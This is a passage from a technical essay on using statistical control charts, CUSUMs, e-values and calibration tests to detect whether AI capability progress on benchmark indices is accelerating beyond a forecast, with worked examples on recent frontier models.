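Charts that add up errors have no such protection. Johnson and Bagshaw investigated them in 1974 and, according to *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019), proposed a formula for adjusting the average run length of a CUSUM chart on AR(1) data. *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures* (Byrd, 1980) details the theory, which treats the running total as approximately Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The relevant variance is then how much the total's variance grows per result in the long run. For an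 AR(1) series, this is the variance of one error multiplied by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), a factor of 1.9 at φ = 0.3 and 4 at φ = 0.6.

For a CUSUM with no allowance, the average wait for a false alarm is proportional to the square of the height divided by this variance, so at φ = 0.6 false alarms come four times as often. With an allowance, the wait grows roughly exponentially with the allowance times the height, divided by the same variance, so a fourfold increase in variance shortens it far more. By this approximation, a CUSUM with the usual settings, which averages 465 results between false alarms with independent errors, would average only a few tens at φ = 0.6. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) calculated run lengths numerically for AR(1) data with added measurement error and also found that correlation can change them significantly.

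### Charting the residuals of a time-series model

Alwan and Roberts (1988), in *Time-Series Modeling for Statistical Process Control*, proposed fitting a time-series model to capture the correlation in the data, then charting the model's residuals. These are the differences between each result and the model's prediction from earlier results. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the ordinary control limits apply. A second chart shows the fitted values, so the reader can see how the series wanders.

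The drawback is that the model adapts to the change it is supposed to reveal. If the average of an AR(1) series jumps, the first residual afterwards contains the whole jump. The next prediction already includes φ times the jump, so every later residual contains only the fraction 1 − φ of it. The average waits below come from Wieringa's formulas for limits at three standard deviations and are counted from the first result after the jump. Jump sizes are in standard deviations of the series itself.

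| Autocorrelation φ | Jump of one standard deviation | Jump of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 results | 6 results |
| 0.3 | 83 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 223 | 11 |

The last entry is short because, at φ = 0.9, the shocks are small compared with the series, so a jump of two standard deviations of the series nearly always pushes the first residual outside the control limits. If a smaller jump does not, the chart may take hundreds of results to detect it.

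The first residual may not have that advantage for AI progress. *Assignable causes and autocorrelation* points out that in many industrial processes the disturbance is subject to the same inertia as the ordinary variation, and that a chart of the raw observations can then be effective. A new training method that spreads from one lab to the others over a year would also take effect gradually, so the first residual would not show a sudden jump.

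Wieringa tried to repair the residual chart by adding back φ times a moving estimate of the current level. At φ = 0.9, this version detects a jump of one standard deviation after 67 to 78 results, depending on how quickly the estimate adapts. That is fewer than the plain residual chart takes, but more than the 44 needed when the data are independent.

The method also depends on having the right model. Byrd shows algebraically that when a forecaster fits the wrong model, the prediction errors follow a time-series model of their own instead of being independent. Larsen and colleagues add that residuals are harder to interpret than the original data. A forecaster can tell a policymaker that GPT-6 Astra beat its forecast by 4.6 points, but would need a paragraph to explain a residual from an AR(1) model.

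### Wider and simulated limits

The alternative is to chart the original errors and adjust the limits. In Wieringa's calculations, this chart detects shifts almost as quickly as it would with independent data for φ up to 0.6, and becomes much less sensitive only at 0.9. It is therefore better for a forecaster who expects moderate positive autocorrelation, provided the limits are based on the full scatter of the errors.

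Larsen and colleagues set limits by simulation. Their program generates data from a sound process, charts them until a false alarm occurs, and records the wait. It repeats this 21,512 times for each candidate limit, enough to estimate an average wait of 370 results to within about five, and keeps the limit whose average wait is closest to the target. They applied this method to a test that looks for a jump at any point within a moving window, and compared the test with a CUSUM of one-step prediction errors. The two performed similarly when well tuned, but the window test was more likely to identify when the jump occurred.

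Simulation can estimate the actual false-alarm rate of any rule used with a frozen line, including a CUSUM or a run of five. The program draws eight baseline results and a series of new ones around a known trend, fits a line to the eight, runs the chart on the rest, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting rate includes the effect of the correlation from the shared line. The forecaster does not need to estimate autocorrelation if they are willing to assume that the models' own scatter is independent.

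If the scatter isn't independent, the simulation needs a value for φ, and errors in that value affect the limits. Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation*, simulated charts whose mean, scatter and φ were all estimated from the same baseline. Even with 100 baseline results, the average interval between false alarms was usually shorter than the intended 370 results. They therefore widened the limits with a bootstrap correction meant to leave only a 10% chance of too short an interval. With a baseline of 100 and φ = 0.6, the interval was still too short in about 13% of simulations, compared with 23% for a correction that assumed independence. At φ = 0.8 the figures were 16% and 35%.

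*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* gives 100 to 125 observations as the standard guideline for setting up an industrial control chart. It also describes the crudest remedy for correlation, which is to keep only one observation in every *N* so that those kept are nearly independent. This is practical for a factory that measures every second, although its reaction time rises *N*-fold. Keeping every other record model would leave an AI forecaster with one result every three and a half months.

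### One test of all the new results

Gregory Chow's forecast test, which he published in 1960, avoids the correlation from the shared line by asking one question about all the new results together. The forecaster fits one line to the eight baseline results and another to all thirteen. If the forecast is sound, adding the five new results should raise the sum of squared residuals by about as much as five ordinary results would. With *m* new results,

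*F* = ((RSS of all − RSS of baseline) / *m*) / (RSS of baseline / (*n* − 2)),

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. In the example, the RSS rises from 3.66 to 14.93, so *F* is (11.27/5)/0.61 = 3.7. With 5 and 6 degrees of freedom, a sound forecast gives an *F* this large about 7% of the time, and the 95% threshold is 4.4. Three errors crossed their 95% limits one at a time, but the five together do not reach that level.

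The test accounts exactly for the uncertainty in the line, but it gives a single verdict without showing which result was unusual or when the trend changed. It also loses power because it covers every possible departure at once, including a model far above the forecast followed by one far below it. A forecaster mainly worried about a faster pace can test for that pattern alone by letting the line bend on 1 January 2026 and checking whether the bend differs from zero. The estimated bend is 7.1 points a year, which is 4.1 standard errors from zero. A sound forecast would produce such a result about 0.7% of the time.

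The difference between 7% and 0.7% comes entirely from the choice of question, so reporting 0.7% is honest only if the dated note already named that test and date.

Repeating either test after every new model also raises the false-alarm rate, because each repeat is another chance to reject a sound forecast. Testing only on a few dates set in advance, such as the end of each year, keeps the number of repeats small.

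### Refitting after every result

Another way to remove the correlation is to refit the line after each new model and use it to forecast only the next one. The resulting errors, called recursive residuals, are independent if the models' scatter around the trend is independent. A least-squares line is uncorrelated with the residuals around it, and the earlier one-step errors are combinations of those residuals. The error in the latest line is therefore uncorrelated with those earlier errors.

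The table compares the errors measured from the frozen line with the one-step errors. It standardises each one-step error by the scatter estimated from all earlier results.

| Result | Error, frozen line | Slope of refitted line (points a year) | One-step error | Standardised one-step error | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | +0.2 | 11.6 | +0.2 | 0.2 | ±2.45 |
| March | +1.3 | 11.7 | +1.2 | 1.4 | ±2.36 |
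| April | +3.2 | 12.2 | +2.6 | 2.9 | ±2.31 |
| June | +2.9 | 13.0 | +1.4 | 1.1 | ±2.26 |
| September | +4.6 | 13.4 | +2.3 | 1.9 | ±2.23 |

April is now the only signal. GPT-6 Astra was the farthest from the frozen line, but it is inside the limits here because the updated line already includes the April and June results. After September, the line's slope is 14.1 points a year.

Refitting is useful for forecasting the next model, but it is a poor test of whether the December 2025 forecast still holds, and it can permanently hide a gradual acceleration. Suppose the pace rises steadily, so that the true path is a parabola, and the forecaster keeps refitting a straight line to all the results so far. The newest results lie above the line, but the curvature also moves older results away from it, which increases the estimated scatter. With many evenly spaced results, the gap between the latest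 result and the line approaches √5, or about 2.2, times the estimated scatter. The average error therefore never reaches a limit at three standard deviations, however strong the acceleration.

The remedy is to run a CUSUM on the one-step errors as well, since it would soon signal if they stayed at two standard deviations on the same side. With the errors converted to equivalent normal values, the total is 2.6 in April, 3.2 in June and 4.4 in September. The frozen chart, with the same conversion, reached 5.9. The one-step total is more trustworthy because the published run lengths assume independent errors, and the one-step errors are much closer to independent. That total stays below the conventional height of 5 but crosses a height of 3. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* (1995) similarly moves the centre line with an exponentially weighted average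 of the data, and adds tracking-signal tests to detect shifts better.

Keeping both lines takes almost no extra work. The frozen line shows how far the original forecast is from the results, and the refitted line shows whether each new model's result was surprising given all earlier results.

### Eight results cannot measure autocorrelation

The joint test and the one-step errors remove the correlation that comes from the shared line, but not the correlation that comes from wandering, model families or joint scoring. One could try to estimate the remaining correlation from the baseline. In the example, the correlation between successive baseline residuals is −0.28, which suggests that positive autocorrelation is not a concern.

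An estimated autocorrelation near zero in the baseline doesn't show that the forecast errors are independent. Fitting a line forces the residuals to balance around zero at both ends, which lowers their estimated autocorrelation. For eight evenly spaced results with independent errors, the estimate averages about −0.25. If the true autocorrelation were 0.5, it would still average only about zero. Individual estimates typically vary by about 0.3 around those averages, so the baseline can't distinguish independent errors from errors with an autocorrelation of 0.5.

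The same mechanism shrinks the estimated scatter. With a true autocorrelation of 0.5, the *s*² of an eight-result baseline averages 64% of the true variance, because the line follows part of the correlated variation in the errors. The limits are therefore too narrow from the start.

The forecaster can't estimate φ from the data, so they have to assume a range and check whether the conclusion holds across it. The next table repeats the joint test and the test for a bend with three values of φ, treating each result as correlated with the one before it regardless of the time between them. Each entry is the probability that a sound forecast would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

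| Assumed φ | *F* in the joint test | Chance, joint test | Chance, test for a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 17% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 31% | 6% |

Moderate autocorrelation in the forecast errors is enough to make the five 2026 results unremarkable on the joint test. The evidence for a faster pace is less sensitive to autocorrelation, but it is no longer significant at the usual 5% level when φ = 0.6. Even without autocorrelation, moving the start of the baseline back to o1-mini raises the p-value of the joint test to 33% and the p-value for a bend in the trend to about 5%.

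The table has no single correct value of φ. A φ of 0.6 would mean that a model 2 points above the trend is followed, on average, by one 1.2 points above it, which seems possible when one company produces most of the records. The dated note should therefore list the values of φ the forecaster considers plausible, and say whether an alarm must occur under all of them or only the middle one.

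## Monitoring with very few models

At seven record models a year, an AI forecaster would need more than 14 years to collect the 100 to 125 baseline observations that *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* gives as the industrial guideline. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated charts of single measurements with baselines of different lengths and recommended at least 300 observations, which would take about 43 years. For a chart of variance, *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends at least 100 baseline samples of five measurements each. The worked example has only eight results, and waiting for more would not help because the trend would probably change before enough accumulated.

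### What a short baseline does to the false-alarm rate

The 95% limits in the worked example give a false alarm on 5% of results, averaged over all the baselines that chance could have produced, but a forecaster has only one baseline. If its eight results happened to lie close together, the estimated scatter *s* is too small and every later limit is too narrow.

With six degrees of freedom, *s* is less than 0.61 times the true scatter for one baseline in ten, and more than 1.33 times the true scatter for one in ten. These figures assume that the fitted line is exactly right and only the scatter is uncertain.

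| Baseline | *s* as a share of the true scatter | False-alarm rate of the 95% limits | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter than nine in ten | 0.61 | 14% | 7 results (1 year) |
| Middle | 0.94 | 2.1% | 48 results (7 years) |
| More scattered than nine in ten | 1.33 | 0.1% | 890 results (over a century) |

Three forecasters could follow the same procedure correctly and get these three charts, and none could tell from eight results which chart they had.

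When control limits are estimated from few measurements, early false alarms become more common even though the average run length, the average number of results before an alarm, increases. In Quesenberry's simulations, the average wait for a false alarm was 370 results with limits at three known standard deviations, 574 with limits estimated from 100 measurements, and 1,106 with limits estimated from 50. The standard deviation of the waits rose from 370 to about 1,200 and then 8,900. A few baselines gave very wide limits and very long waits, which raised the average. Real changes also took longer to detect. With 50 baseline measurements, the average wait for a shift of one standard deviation was 91 results instead of 44.

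The average wait for a false alarm can be meaningless when the baseline is as short as the example's. On a chart with a flat centre line and limits at three estimated standard deviations, that average is infinite if the baseline has ten results or fewer. The wait grows roughly as e^(9*r*²/2), where *r* is the ratio of the estimated scatter to the true scatter, while the probability of a large *r* shrinks roughly as e^(−ν*r*²/2), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The average is therefore finite only if ν is greater than 9.

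*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) describes a more useful criterion, in which the user sets the shortest acceptable average run length for a chart in use and the share of possible baselines that may fall short of it. If an AI forecaster wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for nine baselines in ten, the multiplier has to rise from 2.45 to 1.96/0.61, or about 3.2, counting only the uncertainty in the scatter. In the worked example, April and June are then no longer signals, but September still is.

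### Charts that start without a separate baseline

Douglas Hawkins's self-starting CUSUM, from 1987, avoids the separate baseline by updating its estimates with each new result. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, give the formulas. Each new result *X*ₙ is compared with the mean and standard deviation of the earlier ones:

*W*ₙ = (*X*ₙ − mean of the first *n* − 1) / (standard deviation of the first *n* − 1).

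A second step converts *W*ₙ into the equivalent normal value, as in the adjusted CUSUM of the worked example:

*U*ₙ = Φ⁻¹(*F*ₙ₋₂(*W*ₙ √((*n* − 1)/*n*))).

Here *F*ₙ₋₂ is the cumulative distribution function of Student's *t* with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, and Φ⁻¹ converts the resulting probability to a standard normal value. If the process is stable and its readings are normal and independent, the *U* values are also independent, however few results came before. The CUSUM then uses *U* in place of the standardised error and keeps its usual heights and run lengths. Quesenberry's Q chart (1991) plots the *U* values directly against limits at −3 and +3.

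For a series with a trend, the forecaster converts the standardised one-step errors from the previous section in the same way, with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom. Three results are enough to fit a line and get a very rough estimate of scatter, so charting can begin with the fourth, which in the worked example is o3-pro, in June 2025.

| Release | Model | *U* | CUSUM (allowance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
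| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | −0.1 | 0 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | −1.2 | 0 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | +1.0 | 0.5 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | +1.2 | 1.1 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | +1.3 | 1.6 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | +2.3 | 3.5 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | +1.1 | 4.0 |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | +1.7 | **5.2** |

The Q chart never signals because no value comes near 3. The CUSUM passes the usual threshold of 5 in September. The one-step CUSUM in the previous section reached only 4.4 because it started from zero in February 2026, whereas this one carries over 0.8 from the strong results of late 2025.

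Self-starting charts are weak at detecting early changes. Suppose the average of a series without a trend rises by one standard deviation after eight stable results. Each high result raises the running mean, so the first lies a full standard deviation above it on average, but the ninth only half. From then on, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 stops climbing on average. Its average gains up to that point total less than 2, so it reaches a height of 5 only if random scatter pushes it up. Quesenberry (1993), in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables*, also found that the usual test, one point beyond three standard deviations, was generally poor at detecting lasting shifts on his Q-charts.

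Statisticians disagree about whether self-starting charts solve the problem of short baselines. In 2015, Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer showed by simulation that the average wait for a false alarm varies a lot with the first few readings. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires fresh warm-up readings after every signal, so over many runs a user's waits average out to the stated figure. They say the objection applies only to people who keep restarting from the same warm-up data. They add that an ordinary *t*-test would fail the same standard, because its error rate also changes if one of the two sample means is held fixed.

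Their argument is sound for a factory that restarts its chart many times. But an AI forecaster may see one or two signals in a decade, and collecting three new results takes about five months. The forecaster will be tempted to restart from the old baseline, and Lombard and Hawkins accept that the stated run length no longer holds in that case.

### Prior information on slope and scatter

A forecaster usually knows something about the pace and scatter of AI progress before the baseline begins. Bayesian charts use this knowledge as a prior distribution, which new results gradually outweigh. *Predictive Control Charts (PCC)* (2022) proposes a chart that calculates a region where the next result should fall, signals if the result lies outside it, and then updates the region. Historical data get a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is typically one divided by the number of historical results,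 so that together they count as much as a single new one. With normal data and no prior information, the method reduces exactly to the Q chart.

The paper compares the two methods in simulated series of 30 results, with one outlier of 2.5 or 3 standard deviations at the fifth, fifteenth or twenty-fifth. For normal data, prior information improved detection, most of all at the fifth result, when the Q chart has little data. However, these priors were centred on the true average, and the historical data came from the same process as the new results. AI forecasters can't count on that, since the trend before 2024 was much slower than the one after it. The method is also designed to detect isolated outliers. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) lists a related method, the predictive ratio CUSUM, for shifts that persist.

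For a trend line, a simple version needs two formulas. If the prior value of the scatter is *s*₀, with the weight of ν₀ degrees of freedom, the combined estimate is

*s*²(combined) = (ν₀*s*₀² + ν*s*²) / (ν₀ + ν).

If the prior value of the slope is *b*₀, with variance *v*₀, and the baseline's slope *b* has variance *v*, the combined slope is

*b*(combined) = (*b*/*v* + *b*₀/*v*₀) / (1/*v* + 1/*v*₀).

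Suppose the forecaster thinks the scatter is probably about 1.1 points, the size of the measurement error in the September edition of the index, and gives this belief six degrees of freedom. Combining it with the estimate from the data gives a scatter of 0.95 points with 12 degrees of freedom. For September 2026, the 95% limit widens from ±3.2 to ±3.4 points because the scatter is larger, while the 99.73% limit narrows from ±6.3 to ±5.9 because the combined estimate is less likely than *s* to be far too small. April and September remain signals at 95%, but June does not.

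The slope changes less. Ho and colleagues forecast a rise of about 13 ECI points a year, with a standard error of about 1.3. Combining their forecast with the baseline's 11.6 gives 12.1, which lowers September's error from 4.6 points to 4.1. But their forecast used several of the models in the baseline, so giving it full weight would count those models twice. Half weight gives 11.9. The choice of weight also belongs in the dated note.

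### Looking after every new model

Suppose a forecaster averages all the standardised errors so far after each new model, and rejects the forecast if that average is significant at the 5% level. If the errors are independent, a sound forecast has a 14% chance of being rejected within the first five models, 19% within ten and 25% within twenty. This chance approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

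If the number of looks *N* is known and small, the forecaster can make each test stricter. *Predictive Control Charts (PCC)* uses the Šidák correction, which sets the false-alarm rate of each test at

α = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/*N*)

to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. For the five results of 2026, α is 1.02%. A sound forecast would produce an error as large as September's 1.2% of the time, so no result in the example is a signal after the correction. The correction assumes independent tests and is too strict when they are positively correlated, as these are, so September is a borderline case.

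Forecasters rarely know how many models will be released, and tests based on e-values don't require them to. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the forecast is sound. For a suspected upward shift of δ standard deviations, one e-value is the likelihood ratio that the CUSUM is based on, e^(δ*z* − δ²/2). The forecaster multiplies the e-values of successive results. The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the forecast at fair odds. If the forecast is sound, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20 by Ville's inequality, however often the forecaster checks.

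With δ = 1 and the five *U* values of 2026, the product is 0.7 in February, 1.6 in March, 10 in April, 18 in June and 58 in September, so it first passes 20 in September. If the forecaster had split the stake equally between bets on an upward and a downward shift, the September product would be about 29, which is still a signal.

This protection slows detection when the change comes late. While the forecast is sound, the logarithm of the product falls by half a point per result on average, so after 20 sound results it would be near −10. If scores then shifted up by one standard deviation, the product would need about 26 results, or almost four years, to reach 20. A CUSUM needs about ten because it never falls below zero. A poor guess at δ can also slow detection. If the true shift is half a standard deviation and the forecaster has assumed one, the logarithm doesn't rise at all on average.

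A variant recovers most of the speed by adding a fresh stake of 1 before each result. Its total *M* follows

*M*ₙ = (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1) × e^(δ*z* − δ²/2).

If the forecast is sound, *M* grows by 1 per result on average, so it takes at least 70 results on average, or about a decade, to reach 70. A threshold of 70 therefore allows at most about one false alarm a decade. In the example, *M* is 30 in April, 55 in June and 181 in September. The threshold limits how often false alarms happen, but it no longer guarantees that there will probably never be one.

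This variant and the CUSUM work better than a single product for monitoring a forecaster with no end date. A single product suits a question with a fixed start, such as whether a forecast published last December was already wrong. Both kinds of e-value correct only for the extra false alarms from repeated checking, not for errors that are correlated or biased for other reasons.

### More models, benchmarks or questions

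Charting every release instead of only the records would provide more data. Ho and colleagues assume around 60 models a year in their simulations. Spread evenly over a year, that many models would give a more precise estimate of the slope than the example's eight records only if their scatter around the trend were below about 1.9 points. The actual scatter is probably larger. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored the equivalent of 4.5 ECI points below o1, although OpenAI released it two months later. Claude Opus 4 came out a month after o3 and scored about 6 points lower. Smaller and cheaper models would add more scatter.

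Models are also not independent of each other. If *m* results all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average contains as much information as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent results. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred results are worth about two. Several versions of one model, released on the same day with different settings, could easily be that closely related. All releases also answer a different question, since their average can speed up because small companies are catching up while the best models improve at the old pace.

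Factories with short production runs subtract each product's target from its measurements and plot several products on one chart. AI forecasters could similarly combine their errors on many benchmarks, but benchmarks overlap heavily. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation among models on benchmarks they shared. Five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. A forecaster with 133 charts therefore has closer to two independent charts than to 133, and the extra ones add false alarms.

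The public scores in this data set cover only 23% of model-benchmark pairs, and many of the scores are reported by developers, so two may not be the exact number. The redundancy is still a good reason not to treat benchmarks as separate evidence.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that random variation in a model's answers can change a score by 1 to 3 points between runs, and that different test software can change it by more than 5. Averaging many benchmarks, as ECI already does, reduces these errors. But averaging can't reduce the differences between models that would remain if each were measured perfectly, or produce more than seven records a year.

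Question-level results have the same limit, because more questions make one model's score more precise but don't add evidence about other models. For a model that can solve half the questions, the score's standard error is about 7.6 percentage points on the 43 questions in Tier 4 of FrontierMath and 0.4 on the roughly 16,000 in MMLU. Question-level data are more useful for building the index. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any information. They see question-level results as the remedy, but these aren't published for many benchmarks.

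### What a chart of record models leaves out

A record tends to come from a model that was lucky as well as good, so records are biased upward. If this bias is constant, it affects the baseline too and cancels out of the forecast error, but it doesn't cancel out if it changes. The highest of four scores drawn from the same normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of sixteen is 1.77 above. If the number of competing models rose from four to sixteen and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, records would rise by about 2.2 points with no change in the underlying trend, which is more than two months of progress at the forecast pace.

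Charting only record-setting models also hides slowdowns. A model that sets no record never appears, so a stall produces missing points instead of negative errors. The forecaster can detect a stall by comparing the standing record with the lower limit on fixed dates, but detection is slow when the last record was high. If no model had beaten GPT-6 Astra's 167, the lower 95% limit in the example would not have risen above that score until June 2027, more than nine months after Astra's release.

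The gaps between records also give evidence about slowdowns. If records arrived at random at a constant average rate of one every 53 days, only 5% of gaps would last longer than 159 days. Real records don't arrive quite at random, because companies time their releases against each other, but a gap of more than five months would be a reason to look more closely. A chart of the leading companies' main releases can show a slowdown directly, but its points will scatter more.

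### How long a faster pace takes to detect

In the worked example, a doubled pace from 1 January 2026 would add 11.6 points a year to the forecast error. Meanwhile, the limits widen. A new model has an even chance of crossing a limit when the average error equals it, if the baseline's estimate of scatter is right. The 95% limit satisfies

11.6τ = 2.45 × 0.78 × √(1.125 + (0.49 + τ)²/0.833),

where τ is the time since the change in years and 0.49 is the time from the average baseline date to 1 January. The solution is 0.22 years, or 2.6 months. With the multiplier of 4.90 for the 99.73% limit, it is six months.

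| Pace from 1 January 2026 | Even chance of crossing the 95% limit | Even chance of crossing the 99.73% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the forecast | after 6 months | after 21 months |
| 2 times | after 2.6 months | after 6 months |
| 3 times | after 1.2 months | after 2.6 months |

If the pace rose by less than about 36%, the average error would never reach the 99.73% limit.

Whether the chart detects a change also depends on when models are released. The next table shows the chance, given the actual 2026 release dates, that each result would have been a signal if the pace had doubled.

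| Result | 95% limit | 99.73% limit |
|---|---|---|
| February | 10% | under 1% |
| March | 33% | under 1% |
| April | 81% | 6% |
| June | 98% | 32% |
| September | over 99% | 87% |

The 95% limit would probably have signalled in April and the strict one in September, since no record appeared in July or August. A CUSUM with a height of 5, applied to the average path of the errors, would have signalled in June. The 95% limit is faster, but it has up to a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in five results when the forecast is sound, compared with at most 1.3% for the strict limit.

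### The simulation by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind report a detection time close to that of the 95% limit. They simulated AI models whose capability rises along a straight line that becomes steeper after a break. In one setup, they drew 600 models at random dates over ten years, added normally distributed scatter with a standard deviation of 0.05 units on their scale (about 1.2 ECI points), and created 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores between set bounds, such as 5% and 95%. Their method used these scores, not the true capabilities.

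The method estimates each model's capability from the scores, then fits two joined lines to the capabilities of the frontier models over time, choosing the date of the break as part of the fit. It signals an acceleration if the slope ratio, the slope after the break divided by the slope before it, exceeds a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. The method detected a fourfold rise only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

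Ho and colleagues then ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration. It falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If one window in ten contained a real doubling and the method detected every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues fairly describe the method as a tool for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

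The rule is both fast and prone to false alarms because it compares an estimated ratio with a threshold without accounting for the ratio's uncertainty. The slope after a recent break is very uncertain. If one model comes out a month after the break and its scatter is 0.05 units, the slope from the break to that model has a standard error of 0.6 units a year, about as large as the pace of 0.55. If the model comes out three months after the break, the standard error is 0.2. Because the method also searches for the best break date, it can pick whichever recent stretch looks steepest. A control limit widens when there is little data, so it would reject many of these alarms, but it would also take longer to confirm the real ones.

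On real data, the method found a break in spring 2024, which the paper's text dates to April and a figure caption to March. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, similar to the change found by Epoch AI's own break test. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the paper's threshold of 2, so the largest known change of pace in the index did not count as an acceleration under the paper's rule. The paper still treats it as real, partly because METR's time horizons show a similar change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75. A lower threshold would have detected both changes but produced more false alarms.

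This historical test doesn't show how quickly the method would have detected the change in 2024, because Ho and colleagues ran it on data that extended more than a year past the break. In a separate check, which gives some idea of what a forecaster would have seen, they fitted a line to the frontier models up to the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Most of the evidence for the change came from reasoning models, beginning with o1-mini that month.

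## Forecasts that people give as ranges

Many capability forecasts come from surveys in which each respondent gives a median, and sometimes a range, for a benchmark score on a future date. The forecaster's range can supply the control limits, which can't be computed from residual scatter because there is no fitted line. The chart then tests the width of the range as well as the median.

### From a percentile to a point on the chart

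If a forecaster gives a full probability distribution, the first step is to find the share of it that lies below the published result. This share is the result's percentile, which statisticians call the probability integral transform. If the forecasts are sound, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever the units, so a test score and a time horizon can share a chart. According to *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), a histogram of the percentiles skews to one side if the forecasts are biased, forms a U shape if the ranges are too narrow, and has a hump in the middle if they are too wide.

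The second step converts the percentile to the equivalent normal value *z*, as the adjusted CUSUM in the worked example did. The 50th percentile becomes 0, the 84th becomes +1 and the 97.5th becomes +1.96. The *z* values are standardised errors, so the limits and running totals from the earlier sections apply to them. *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025) uses Berkowitz's 2001 test, which makes the same conversion and then checks whether the values have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no serial correlation. A mean above 0 indicates that AI did better than forecast, and a variance above 1 indicates that the ranges were too narrow. For questions about dates, the forecaster has to reverse the sign of *z*, because an early date means fast progress.

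Most published forecasts give only a median and two percentiles. A practical approximation fits half of a normal distribution on each side of the median:

*z* = *q* × (result − median) / (stated percentile − median),

using the stated percentile on the same side as the result. Here *q* is the normal value of that percentile, which is 0.84 for the 80th, 1.28 for the 90th and 1.64 for the 95th, and negative for the matching low percentiles.

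Epoch AI gave a 90% interval for the ECI record in September 2026. Its upper limit was 5.5 points above the centre and GPT-6 Astra's score was 1.7 points above the centre, so *z* = 1.64 × 1.7 / 5.5, or about +0.5, which is the 69th percentile. Measured against the line frozen in December 2025, the same score is at about the 99th percentile.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher at METR, published a forecast as a range on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in early 2026. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she judged that forecast too low. She explains there that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she had raised her median because the recent pace might be faster.

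Her range is lopsided in hours but almost symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where the 20th percentile is 0.68 doublings below the median and the 80th is 0.74 above. The formula therefore works best with doublings.

| Possible result | Doublings from the median | *z* | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | −1.0 | −1.2 | 11th |
| 16 hours | −0.6 | −0.7 | 23rd |
| 48 hours | +1.0 | +1.1 | 87th |
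| 96 hours | +2.0 | +2.3 | 99th |

The 95% limits, at *z* = ±1.96, are 8 and 79 hours. To reach 79 hours by the end of December, the record would have had to double about every three and a half months from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Because METR's current tasks have a 16-hour ceiling, the chart could show that Cotra's forecast was much too high but not that it was much too low. If the year ends with a record of "more than 16 hours", the result is somewhere above the 23rd percentile of her distribution, and the best course is to leave it off the chart.

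Two percentiles also don't determine the tails of the distribution. Under a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding 96 hours is 1.1%. Under Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same 80th percentile, the chance is 3.8%, and *z* falls from 2.3 to 1.8. Only the normal curve gives a signal at 95%, although both curves fit everything Cotra stated. The dated note should therefore name the curve.

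### Whose range to use

Survey organisers have to combine the distributions that respondents give. For the 2025 survey described below, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines the group forecast as the median of the respondents' medians, which is a single number with no range.

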